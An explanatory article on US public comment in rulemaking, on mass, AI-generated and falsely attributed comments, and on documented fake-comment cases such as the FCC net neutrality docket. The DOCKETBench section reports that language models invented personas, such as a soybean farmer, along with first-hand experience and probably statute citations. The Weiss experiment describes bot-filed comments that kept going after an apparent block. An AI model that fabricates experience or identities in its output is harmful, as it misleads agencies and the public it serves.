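# AI-written public comments and machine reading of comments in AI rulemaking

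## How public comment works and what an agency must do with it

Public comment lets anyone send written views on a government's planned rule before officials decide on it. In the United States it usually takes the form of notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the comments it receives before making the rule final. Federal agencies have worked this way since the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, and they now also take comments on artificial intelligence policy, through proposed rules and less formal requests for views. Campaigns use language models to write comments in bulk, sometimes under the names of people who never agreed, and agencies use them to sort and summarise what arrives. The worry is that a single comment with a new and important fact in it will no longer reach anyone who can act on it. Much of the best evidence comes from rules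 on air quality, telecoms and food, so conclusions about AI policy are often inferences.

### From proposal to final rule

Congress tends to write laws in broad terms and leave the details to agencies, whose rules then bind people much as a statute does. An agency may begin a rule because Congress ordered it to, because an accident or new data exposed a problem, or because someone petitioned for one. Its staff draft a proposal. If the proposal has large economic effects or raises important policy issues, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it first. The agency then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with the agency's legal authority and either the terms of the proposed rule or the issues involved. It also opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, the comments and the final document. Most agencies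 solicit comments mainly through Regulations.gov, a website that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs.

The comment period comes next and normally lasts 30 to 60 days, or 180 days or more for complex rules, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). Agencies generally have no duty to consider late comments. Some hold hearings or add a second period in which people can reply to each other's comments.

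When the comment period closes, the agency must base its decision on the record, meaning the comments, data, expert opinion and facts gathered so far. It may abandon the rule, or go ahead with minor changes or changes that grow logically out of the proposal. If the comments persuade it to make major changes, it may publish a supplemental proposal and ask for comments again. OIRA reviews significant rules a second time before they become final. The final rule appears in the Federal Register with a statement of its basis and purpose and the agency's responses to comments. It generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

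Anyone harmed by a rule can usually challenge it in court. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* lists the grounds on which a judge may strike a rule down: the agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously, exceeded its statutory authority, infringed a constitutional right, or skipped a legally required procedure. Most disputes over comments have been about the first ground, where the judge asks whether the agency used reasoning to arrive at the rule.

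### Why comments are not votes

Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, entitles interested persons to submit "data, views, or arguments", which can include a laboratory result, a legal objection or one line of support. But the Office of the Federal Register explains that an agency may not base its final rule on the number of comments for it compared with the number against. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells the public in *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments* that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. It also advises commenters to state their credentials and relevant experience, which is one reason a false name on a comment can do damage.

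In its guide to writing adverse comments, the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026) explains that an agency answers distinct arguments, so it need not reply to each letter or give an argument more weight because many people made it. The firm concludes that form comments sent in bulk generally do not matter to later litigation. Officials may still take note of public feeling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledges that support or opposition may help guide important policies.

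### Which comments an agency must answer

Section 553 requires an agency to consider "the relevant matter presented" but does not explicitly require a response. Courts added that requirement, as the legal scholar Levin (2025) recounts in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*. For decades, judges treated an agency's silence on an important objection as a sign of poor reasoning, and so as a ground for finding a rule arbitrary. Then the Supreme Court, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), described responding as a step in the procedure, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

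That sentence was an aside in a case about whether the Labor Department could reverse its reading of an overtime rule for mortgage-loan officers without taking comments. The Court held that it could. The aside also fits poorly with the Court's older principle that judges may not add procedures to those in the APA. Levin nonetheless regards the duty as secure. Appeals courts have relied on the sentence without qualification, and four justices who at least sometimes say they follow the bare text of statutes cited it in a later dissent. Agencies are now expected to answer significant comments even in rulemakings that nobody is likely to challenge.

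Courts have had trouble defining the "significant" comments that an agency must answer. Under a common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting it would require a change in the rule. For example, a federal health agency might propose that every hospital using AI software to rank emergency patients must log each time a nurse overrides the ranking. A nurse might comment that her hospital's software locks the patient's record during resuscitation, so staff cannot log an override when overrides matter most. The agency would have to respond, because her comment is relevant and, if she is right, the rule needs an exception or a later deadline for the log entry. It probably would not have to answer a letter complaining that computers have ruined medicine, even if fifty thousand people sent it.

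Judges have also allowed agencies to pass over comments that are obscurely worded, purely speculative, or inconspicuous within a long advocacy document. Courts can disagree about when a comment needs a reply. Levin describes two tax cases in which appeals courts reached different conclusions about the same comment, from the New York Land Conservancy, on a Treasury regulation governing deductions for donated conservation easements. In *Hewitt* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit found that the Treasury had brushed aside a real warning that the rule would deter donors. In *Oakbrook* (2022), the Sixth Circuit found the comment too general to need a reply because it left the Treasury to guess how its concerns related to the provision at issue. Another scholar, Daniel Deacon, has suggested asking whether a comment might have changed the agency's mind. Levin thinks that sets the bar too low, since almost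 any comment might, and would instead ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of it.

Under this doctrine, a single unanswered comment can put a rule at risk. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to the objection that the plan would stop being cost-effective once it covered fewer states. Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that only one comment in a large docket had raised the point, and had done so ambiguously. The same legal standard applies to a rule on AI, so an agency that overlooked one difficult objection in the comments would run the same risk.

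But the duty unevenly protects rare, valuable comments, meaning those that alone, or almost alone, supply a fact, argument or experience that could change the rule. If the nurse mentions the locked record in half a line on page 40 of a general complaint, the agency may be within its rights to miss it, though the fact is just as useful there. Enforcement comes late, and only if someone knows the comment exists and sues. The duty also slows agencies down and, as critics cited by Levin have argued, lets well-funded groups overwhelm them with material they must work through.

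### Requests for information, and consultation outside the United States

A request for information (RFI) asks for views without proposing a binding rule. The duties in section 553 apply to proposed rules and to "the rules adopted". An agency that only asks questions adopts nothing, so the APA does not require it to publish a statement of basis and purpose or to answer significant comments, and a disappointed commenter ordinarily has no rule to challenge. Advance notices of proposed rulemaking, which agencies also issue under names such as "notice of inquiry", are similar. They are a voluntary step outside the APA and cannot by themselves support a final rule, according to the *Regulatory Glossary* of TRG, a training firm. Comments sent at this early stage can still enter the record if a proposal follows. But the *Perez* sentence covers comments that arrive during the comment period, so a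 person who wants a legal claim to an answer should send the point again during that period.

AI policy depends heavily on these weaker forms. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 federal dockets on AI from 10 agencies, including both proposed regulations and RFIs. It includes only dockets that led to some government response, and it counts guidance documents, white papers and reports as responses. An agency writing a white paper may use a comment, ignore it or misread it, and the APA does not require the agency to explain which.

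Agencies also make AI policy through purchasing terms. In July 2026, Robles reported in *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) that contractors had until August 3 to comment on GSA's proposed overhaul of the terms on which agencies buy language models. Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, some of them to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Section 553 exempts matters relating to contracts from its notice-and-comment requirements, along with grants, interpretive rules and general statements of policy, so any duty to take or answer comments on purchasing terms has to come from another law. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, notes in its sourcebook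 on the *Administrative Procedure Act* that agencies often invite comment on exempt matters anyway.

Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union all run consultations open to anyone, but none has a close equivalent of the American rule that a court may strike down a regulation because officials left one significant comment unanswered. A speaker in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151* contrasted the American system with that of many developed countries, which concentrate on engaging particular stakeholders, though these open consultations make the difference one of degree. Canadian departments normally publish draft regulations in the *Canada Gazette* for comment, mainly under a cabinet directive rather than a general statute. Britain has no general statute on consultation either, but its courts have held that a public body that consults must do so while the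 plan can still change, give people enough information and time, and conscientiously take account of the replies. The European Commission has a treaty obligation to consult widely, collects responses through an online portal and usually publishes a summary of them.

### Three kinds of problem comment

In June 2021 ACUS adopted advice on comments that agencies were finding hard to handle. Its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) separates them into mass comments, which people submit in large volumes, often with identical or nearly identical text; computer-generated comments, whose substance comes from software; and falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who did not submit them. These categories concern quantity, authorship and identity, so a comment can fall into one without falling into the others.

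Comments can be mass, computer-generated or falsely attributed, and these labels can apply separately or together. If four thousand members of a patients' association each choose to send its standard letter in favour of the logging rule, those are mass comments, and nothing about them is false. If a night nurse who finds formal English difficult tells a chatbot about the locked record and sends the comment it writes under her own name, that comment is computer-generated, and it may be the most useful one in the docket. If a consultant working for a software vendor writes a letter by hand and signs it with the name of a surgeon who has never seen it, that comment is falsely attributed, even though a human wrote it and sent it only once. All three labels apply if the vendor has a language model write ten thousand differently worded letters and signs them with names from a customer list.

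ACUS said agencies should not treat the three alike. Mass comments mainly take up staff time. Falsely attributed comments harm the people whose names they carry, may break criminal law, and can deceive an agency when the supposed author claims first-hand knowledge. Computer-generated comments raise a legal question, because section 553 gives the right to comment to "interested persons". ACUS expected both computer-generated and falsely attributed comments to have limited, or at least different, informational value. The case of the night nurse gives reason to doubt that judgement for generated comments, meaning those whose text comes mostly from a language model. ACUS made the judgement before chatbots were in common use, when software that wrote comments seldom had a knowledgeable person behind it. ACUS also declined to say what weight, if any, agencies should give to the number of comments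 on one side.

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), by Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, is the study behind the advice. It describes concerns about all three kinds of comment in one docket, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on net neutrality, but concludes that such comments did not amount to a crisis for the regulatory state "at this time". The interviews with agency staff date from 2020, so the conclusion is weak evidence about the present. In April 2026 ACUS sought a consultant for a project on processing public comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026), and in October it asked the public how agencies handle comments.

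### How many comments arrive

The best recent count is by Marcum and Paine (2026), two former federal officials who used to read and answer comments. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, they found 19.77 million published comments on 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov. The average is about 317 per docket, but most dockets receive far fewer because a small number of proposals attract enormous, organised responses. Dockets with thousands of comments were once rare but are becoming more common.

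| Period | Published comments per year, on average |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | 1.52 million |

The increase did not come from agencies opening more dockets. The earliest figure is uncertain because agencies moved to the website gradually. Marcum and Paine warn that about 247,000 comments on dockets from 2006 and earlier may carry the wrong date, a large number compared with the total of about 370,000 for 2000–2007. The more than fivefold rise between the two later periods is more reliable. Language models cannot explain most of that rise, because it began well before they could write a passable letter.

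These figures leave out several agencies that run their own comment systems. The largest omission is the FCC, whose net neutrality proposals alone drew over 20 million comments, more than all the published comments in Marcum and Paine's data. The dataset *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to federal rules, over twice Marcum and Paine's total, so no single figure should be taken as the size of the system.

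A docket's public comment count can also differ from the number of comments posted. Until September 2026, a person submitting an attachment on Regulations.gov could say it represented any number of people up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the docket's count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, whose count went from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal about federal grants, but the true number was a little over 164,000. GSA has since removed the question from the form but has not corrected the old counts. Some gaps have an innocent cause, such as EPA's practice of posting one representative letter in place of thousands of identical ones. As a result, its recent proposal on which waters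 federal law protects shows 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted.

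## How mass comments are produced

A mass comment campaign needs a sponsor, a list of people to comment, their consent, a text, and a way to file each comment in the docket. Language models have mainly changed the text, because a campaign can now word every letter differently at almost no cost. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that energy projects and environmental rules were drawing large volumes of comments, often written with automation tools and AI (quoted in Political Wire, *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process*, 2026).

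### The production chain and what each stage costs

The sponsor may be a company, a trade association, a union or a charity, and it often hires other firms to do the work. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), a coalition of internet providers and trade groups paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments supporting the FCC's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules. That is about 50 cents per comment, covering all the firms involved. According to internal documents described in Fortune (2021), the aim was "volume and intellectual cover" for the FCC's chairman, so the sponsors were largely paying for the number of comments. A campaign on an AI rule would need the same stages, though the prices might differ.

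An association that has its members' email addresses pays almost nothing for its contact list, but a sponsor without members has to buy names or pay someone to recruit supporters. The broadband coalition hired six lead generators (companies that collect people's details for marketers), which were supposed to attract supporters with prizes such as gift cards.

Getting real consent takes time, because someone has to explain the proposal to each person and get a yes. Members of an association give it when they read the association's letter and choose to send it. Other people tick a box to claim a prize without noticing that the small print allows a company to use their name. Some comments are filed with no consent at all. New York investigators found that one company in the net neutrality campaign had "fabricated all or nearly all of the records of consent" in at least three other campaigns,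 according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. They found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. A sponsor that works through contractors can pay for consent without checking that anyone gave it.

Before language models, a campaign could send one letter thousands of times or use software to swap phrases. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Max Weiss, 2019) gives an example from a net neutrality campaign of 1.3 million comments, in which eight phrases with three alternatives each could make 6,561 versions of a single sentence. Researchers could still recognise the letters because every version had the same structure. A language model can rewrite the whole letter, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned in 2023 that this removes the similarity that exposed the campaign. Researchers compiling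 *DOCKET* paid $3 for a model to write 27,936 separate points about proposed rules.

Varying the wording of mass comments saves campaigns money, but agencies then need more time to process them. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) mentions an agency that used software to reduce 300,000 comments on one proposal to 30,000 distinct ones. If a language model had worded all 300,000 differently, text-matching software would have removed far fewer.

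The last stage is submission. In 2021 GSA added a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, to Regulations.gov, along with a separate channel for organisations that file in bulk, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy*. Each organisation using the bulk channel needed a key, which GSA could revoke, and each key could file at most 50 comments a minute and 500 an hour, according to Mark Febrizio's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). One key could still file 12,000 comments a day, so the limit protects the website better than it protects the staff who read the comments. Agencies with their own comment systems may have weaker safeguards.

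Some campaign software now has supporters file their own comments. Bonterra's software, for example, no longer files comments automatically. It gives supporters instructions and a link so they can submit the comment on Regulations.gov. This takes each supporter a little effort and makes it more likely that a real person chose to send the letter.

### Whose comment is it?

Very different commenters can use the same language model. They can be ranked by how much of each comment comes from the person named on it.

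At one end is someone using a chatbot to express their own view. The night nurse described earlier is an example, since the facts and the opinion are hers. Febrizio told Marketplace (2023) that using AI to write a comment is not necessarily wrong, especially if the person agrees with it. The White House's regulatory office said in 2024 that generative AI might help people who are new to the process.

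Advocacy software that writes letters for consenting supporters falls in the middle of the scale, though how much the supporter contributes varies widely by product. Legisletter's *For Public Affairs* advertises AI drafts of comments suited to each person's role, which the person reviews, edits and submits. CiviClick also sells software for federal comment campaigns. Quorum's *AI-Powered Personalization Is the New Standard in Grassroots Advocacy* describes asking supporters why an issue matters to them, then using AI to rewrite their answers around the campaign's priorities. Another Quorum feature turns one message to lawmakers into as many as 300 variants. These are sales descriptions, and Quorum's concern letters to legislators, but the same methods would work on agency comments.

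Throughout this middle range, people can truly consent to their letters even as the letters carry less information. If the nurse describes the locked record in answer to the software's question, a rewrite might keep that detail or replace it with the association's main talking points. An agency that receives 300 variants of a single message receives one argument, even if 300 people sincerely agree with it.

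Comments under invented or stolen identities are at the far end of the scale, because the named person contributes nothing. The model may do the same work for them as it did for the nurse, turning a short instruction into a polished letter. Readers therefore cannot tell from the text alone where a comment belongs on the scale, and a rule against AI-written text would exclude the nurse's comment as well as the fraudulent ones.

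### The 2019 experiment, and what has changed since

In October 2019, Weiss tested whether software could write comments and file them without anyone stopping it. He chose Idaho's request to add work requirements to its Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The federal government took comments on the request, which was not a proposed rule, through a web form similar to the one used for proposed rules.

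Weiss downloaded 18,896 comments on comparable requests from 17 other states and used them to train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The model then wrote 179,034 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A program submitted these over four days. The site appeared to block his computer after 897 comments, but the program submitted the other 104 from different internet addresses. The 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 on the request. Weiss told the government on the first working day after the comment period closed, and withdrew them all.

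He also paid online workers to judge whether comments were written by a person or a machine. The 108 who passed a short qualifying test each judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 generated ones and 50 human ones. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing. They correctly identified 31% of the generated comments and 67% of the human ones, so they called about two-thirds of each kind human. No one who saw a letter from an invented physician identified it as machine-written.

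The survey is weak evidence about agency staff. The workers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, all the comments were short, and Weiss had already thrown out the worst half of what he read. The experiment better supports his point about cost, which he put at under $100 excluding the survey. It cost so little because he used no contact list and sought no consent, and his program entered only the text of each comment. The comments still described invented lives, including a social worker's 35-year career.

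In a 2020 experiment described by the Brennan Center, researchers sent about 35,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators. People wrote half of the emails and OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the other half. On three issues, legislators replied to both kinds at similar rates. On three others, they replied to the AI-written emails only 2% less often on average. A reply does not prove that a legislator believed a person had written the email, since staff may answer every email.

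By the end of 2022, generating comments no longer required the training data or hand selection that Weiss had used. Febrizio asked ChatGPT for a letter of up to 250 words objecting to a Labor Department proposal on when companies may treat workers as independent contractors. It produced a convincing letter, then an equally fluent one in support. Febrizio, who had read hundreds of comments for an earlier study, judged both comparable to the letters in mass campaigns. But the objection claimed that the proposal would make it easier to classify workers as contractors, when the department was trying to stop companies from misclassifying employees that way.

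Febrizio concluded that chatbots were unlikely to break public commenting, because the submission process would still slow down anyone with unlimited text. This is a good reason to doubt that one person could flood the website, although the Brennan Center warned that generative AI might also learn to defeat CAPTCHAs. The argument does not apply to thousands of real supporters who each file a differently worded letter.

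### What models write about real proposals

A generated letter can sound right without containing anything an agency could use. DOCKETBench, a test built from the *DOCKET* data, measures how closely models' feedback matches what people actually told agencies. It covers 558 federal dockets in which people made 43,371 distinct claims, each a specific point about one requirement, such as that a 30-day deadline is too short for small manufacturers. Five models received the requirements in each proposal and had to predict the claims the public would submit. Another model judged whether each generated claim made the same point as a real one. A person who checked 52 of these judgements without seeing the model's answers agreed with it on 87%.

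Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched a human claim. Most of the rest made new points about subjects that people had raised. The models also argued differently from the human commenters, as the table shows for GPT-5 mini, one of the OpenAI models in the test.

| Type of claim | GPT-5 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural, such as a complaint that a requirement is unclear | 60.3% | 15.7% |
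| Based on values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Based on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Asks the agency to modify the provision | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the provision outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |

The first three rows classify the reasoning and the last two classify what the commenter wants, so a claim can appear in both groups. People also concentrated on the parts of a proposal that mattered to them, commenting on 46% of its requirements, while the models commented on 78–99%. The researchers suspect that the legal language of a proposal makes a model write more like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this directly.

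The researchers had each model write as seven kinds of commenter, including a labour union, a company and an ordinary individual, and pooled the results. Assigning these roles raised the models' coverage of human claims by 12–27 percentage points, mostly because four of the five models wrote three to six times as many claims. The share of their claims that matched a human one rose by at most 2.2 points. A model told to write as a union was barely more likely to make the points that real unions had made. The role changed which side the model took much more than the substance of its arguments.

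Giving models facts worked somewhat better. The researchers used retrieval, searching real comments on other dockets for evidence and adding it to the instructions. The share of GPT-5's claims that matched people's claims rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, though it covered fewer of the points people had made. Retrieval also improved citations. Without help, models cited a statute in 1.0% of claims, compared with 15.9% for people. Instructions to argue from the law raised the figure to 85.8%, but the researchers thought these citations were probably invented. With retrieval, the figure was 26.4%, and the evidence came from real comments.

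A low match rate is not always a fault. Half the requirements that drew any comments drew only one or two, so people often make points that nobody else makes, and the test does not measure whether an unmatched claim is correct or useful. The models are no longer the newest, but greater capability did not clearly help within the test, where GPT-5 had the lowest match rate of the five before the researchers added roles or facts. The results apply best to campaigns that give a model only the proposal, and less well to the nurse, who gives it a fact that the proposal does not contain.

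The models invented experience when they were instructed to write complete letters as a real member of the public would and to draw on operational experience where relevant. For a proposal on renewable fuel, GPT-5 wrote as the owner of a small Midwestern business with a delivery fleet. GPT-5 mini, given retrieved evidence, wrote as a soybean farmer and cited real production figures from earlier comments. Told to write as an individual, it described friends and cousins who had taken second jobs or left town. An official could confirm the farmer's figures without discovering that the farmer was invented.

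### Could AI help more people take part?

Invented experience is also the main problem for the most hopeful argument about AI and public comment. In Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* (2023), Febrizio and the regulatory scholar Bridget Dooling argue that a chatbot could help people organise their information and views into a comment more likely to influence an agency. Someone who supports limits on fireworks because they frighten small children and pets could give a chatbot that reason and get back a clear letter. Dooling told Nextgov/FCW that people who write effective comments now tend to belong to organised groups that have done it before. The Brennan Center similarly argues that AI could help people who lack the time or confidence to comment.

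The argument is plausible because presentation affects how agencies read comments. The Brennan Center cites evidence that regulators tend to favour a few detailed technical comments, often from industry, over the many that express values or preferences. In *DOCKET*, about 30% of all comments had technical content, but fewer than 10% of comments from individuals did. A chatbot could help someone connect an experience to the requirement it concerns. It cannot help people who have never heard of the proposal, which Dooling thinks is usually the case, unless it also alerts them to rules that affect them. It could also replace the person's own argument with the kind it usually writes. If models behave in private use as they did in DOCKETBench, someone who wants a rule withdrawn might send a polite request to clarify it.

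Dooling and Febrizio extend the argument to mass campaigns. Most campaign letters do little more than support or oppose a rule. If each one included the sender's own story, an agency might learn about problems it had not expected. But Dooling and Febrizio question whether AI would draw out real stories or fake them, and they say that changing a rule because of convincing but invented facts would be a step backward. They take some comfort in knowing that agency staff work hard to verify what commenters tell them and that courts can review the result. Staff could verify the nurse's account by asking the software's maker whether the record locks during resuscitation. They would find it much harder to verify a commenter's claim that a cousin left town, and could not verify a hundred thousand such claims.

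Dooling and Febrizio are somewhat uneasy even about a large number of authentic, substantive and varied comments, which would break none of the website's rules but could greatly increase the staff's work. They also describe how easy fabrication could harm honest commenters. If officials can no longer tell valid comments from malicious ones, they may start to treat every comment as possibly fake and give all of them less weight. The APA does not let an agency dismiss comments wholesale, but an official can obey it and still be slower to believe a nurse who is the only person to report a problem.

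## Documented cases of fake comments

The best-documented cases of fake comments come from telecoms, air quality, tax, tobacco, guns and federal grants, not AI policy. Several were reported as stories about AI, but showing that a case involved fake AI-written comments requires separate evidence that a language model wrote them and that the people named on them never agreed to send them. The most thorough proof of false names comes from a docket that closed before language models could write a passable letter.

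### The FCC's net neutrality docket

In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Letitia James, the New York attorney general, published the findings of her office's investigation into the comments in May 2021. About 18 million of the comments, or 81%, were fake, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Most of the fake comments came from two unconnected sources on opposite sides of the question.

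The broadband coalition paid for 8.5 million comments supporting repeal. Fortune reported that its lead generators copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that those people had joined the campaign. One company used information stolen in a data breach and posted online. In June 2017 the FCC received a comment urging repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier. The attorney general's report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, opens with this example.

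On the other side, about 9.3 million fake comments supported the existing rules, and investigators traced 7.7 million of them to one college student in California. The student used software to file them under invented names, nearly matching the output of a $4.2 million campaign.

BuzzFeed News investigated the industry's comments in 2019 and reported part of what the attorney general found two years later. Three of the lead generators then agreed with her office to pay more than $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits. Fluent had supplied about 4.8 million fraudulent comments, React2Media about 329,000 and Opt-Intelligence more than 250,000, according to a copy of the press release on the local news site 100 Percent Bronx (2021). Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021) reported that Fluent and React2Media had used the same methods to influence other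 agencies and lawmakers. A second group of suppliers paid a penalty in May 2023 that Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023) dismissed as trivial.

The broadband companies that sponsored the campaign were not penalized. Because James's office had no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud, it did not find that they had broken New York law, though it said their conduct raised "serious concerns", according to Law&Crime. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reported that investigators also concluded the companies had ignored warning signs. The FCC repealed the net neutrality rules in December 2017.

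No language model was involved in this case, but it is still the best available evidence about who commits this kind of fraud and why, because the attorney general could compel companies to hand over their records. Most of the evidence in the later cases comes from reporters, campaigners and agency staff, who did not have that power.

### Emails to California's air regulators

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules on nitrogen oxides from gas-fired furnaces and water heaters, which would have charged a fee to encourage a switch from gas. More than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived before the vote in June. District spokesperson Rainbow Yeung told Canary Media that the number was unusually high.

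The Los Angeles Times later used public records requests to trace the emails to CiviClick, the advocacy software company, and district staff confirmed this. Government Technology republished the investigation. Matt Klink, a Southern California public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. Canary Media described him as having industry ties, but nobody has established who paid him. In February 2026, campaigners calling for a criminal investigation were still asking who had funded the campaign, according to CleanTechnica (2026).

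District staff contacted about 175 of the people named on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Five replied, and three of those said they had not. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were not sent by the people named on them.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker. The Times reported that CiviClick's platform generated them, and the company advertises itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". But a platform that offers AI drafting can also send a campaign's own letter to its supporters' representatives, as advocacy software did for years before language models. CiviClick's chief executive denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, Canary Media reported. The emails' text might help settle the question, and the district keeps a public file of letters on the two rules, South Coast AQMD's *Comment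 Letters to the Board/Committee*. Even if the wording varied, though, a model, a consultant or the senders could have varied it.

The board rejected the proposal by 7 votes to 5. It then voted 7 to 4 to consider less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. Members cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers and doubted that the electricity grid could carry the extra demand, so the emails may not have decided the vote. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the gas rules.

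CleanTechnica reported that CiviClick faces similar allegations in North Carolina. In disputes over gas infrastructure there, constituents told local officials that they had not sent messages attributed to them. Planning Magazine grouped both cases with a San Francisco Bay Area campaign that used a different platform, Speak4. That campaign targeted the Bay Area Air District, which was weighing several standards on toxic air pollution across nine counties.

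The Bay Area campaign was much smaller. According to an opinion article on ArcaMax, the San Francisco Chronicle found that an industry group had used Speak4 to send dozens of comments, and ten residents whose names appeared on them said they had not written them. Ten denials among dozens of messages is a far higher share than three among 20,000. The true rate of false names may differ, since reporters look for people with a complaint, but a few stray errors are unlikely to explain the denials.

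More is also known about this campaign's sponsor than about the one in Los Angeles. Sierra Club (2026) named it as the Common Sense Coalition, which is backed by the Bay Area Council, a business group. The council's members include Chevron, Phillips 66 and the Martinez Refinery Company. Their membership does not show that any of them paid for the emails or knew how the coalition sent them. The Sierra Club asked three district attorneys to investigate whether anyone had broken the law.

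Reports describe Speak4 as AI-powered or say that it advertises its use of AI. As with CiviClick, this shows that the software can use AI, but not that it did so in this campaign. The false names matter more, because an elected board member who reads an email under a resident's name will tend to assume that the resident holds the view in it.

### Sign-ins on Washington State's income tax

In early 2026 Washington State's legislature considered Senate Bill 6346, an income tax on people earning over a million dollars a year. The public can register a position on a bill before a committee hearing by choosing "pro" or "con" on an online form. The form asks for a name, address and contact details and has room for written testimony, but there appears to be no check that any of it is true, according to The Spokesman-Review. Nearly 62,000 people signed in against the bill before its Senate hearing,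 according to Washington Senate Republicans' *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*. More than 100,000 had done so by the House Finance Committee's hearing on 24 February.

Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort* (2026) presented much of this opposition as AI fakery. The number came from Invest in Washington Now, a group that campaigned for the tax. It counted 15,573 duplicate names for the Senate hearing and 22,251 for the House hearing, or 37,824 in total. The group acknowledged that some of these might be different people with a common name such as John Smith, but said that some names appeared 50 or even 100 times. The count of repeated names does not show whether AI was involved.

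A language model would have been of little use here because a sign-in consists of personal details and a choice between two positions. A simple program, or a few determined people with a lot of time, could file thousands of them from a list. Techdirt also pointed to entries made late at night or in quick succession, which suggests automation but does not require a model that can write.

The evidence of false names is better. Senator Victoria Hunt, a co-sponsor of the bill, learned that someone had signed her in against it, GeekWire reported, and other residents found positions falsely recorded under their names. April Berg, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, opened the February hearing by saying that someone seemed to have manipulated the system. An initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, according to the Everett Post. News reports sometimes described these duplicates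 as fake. FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill* discussed them under a subheading about 19,000 fake sign-ins, though a duplicate may result from one person clicking twice.

Republicans replied that the opposition was real. Their Senate leader, John Braun, attributed it to a call for supporters to sign in and said that the legislature blocked bots. Chris Corey, the deputy Republican leader in the House, said his colleagues had found just over 100,000 opponents with unique email addresses, according to Citizen Portal's AI-written meeting summary, *GOP leaders decry proposed income tax, point to disputed sign-in irregularities*. Unique addresses are only modest evidence of real people, because a program can invent an email address as easily as a name.

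Unmitigated Risk's *The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* tested the claims against an export of the sign-ins. It found roughly 2,800 names among the opponents, about 3% of their total, that appeared overnight but never during five days of daytime entries. Among supporters, 807 names, or 8%, appeared in a single five-hour window overnight. Removing both groups left 90,408 opponents and 9,112 supporters.

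This analysis, the most careful of the case, makes it hard to believe that fraud created most of the opposition. It does not show that all 90,000 remaining entries were genuine, because the method would miss false names entered during the day. Nobody has publicly identified who filed the suspicious entries on either side.

Even an accurate count of sign-ins would have been a poor measure of public opinion. KUOW, a public radio station, noted that sign-ins better reflect how well interest groups organise their members. The legislature passed the tax anyway. According to OPB's *Foes of Washington income tax race to collect initiative signatures* (2026), the tax is due to begin in 2028 and apply to an estimated 21,000 filers, and opponents have begun collecting signatures to repeal it.

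### Bots that ticked boxes and bots that filled in templates

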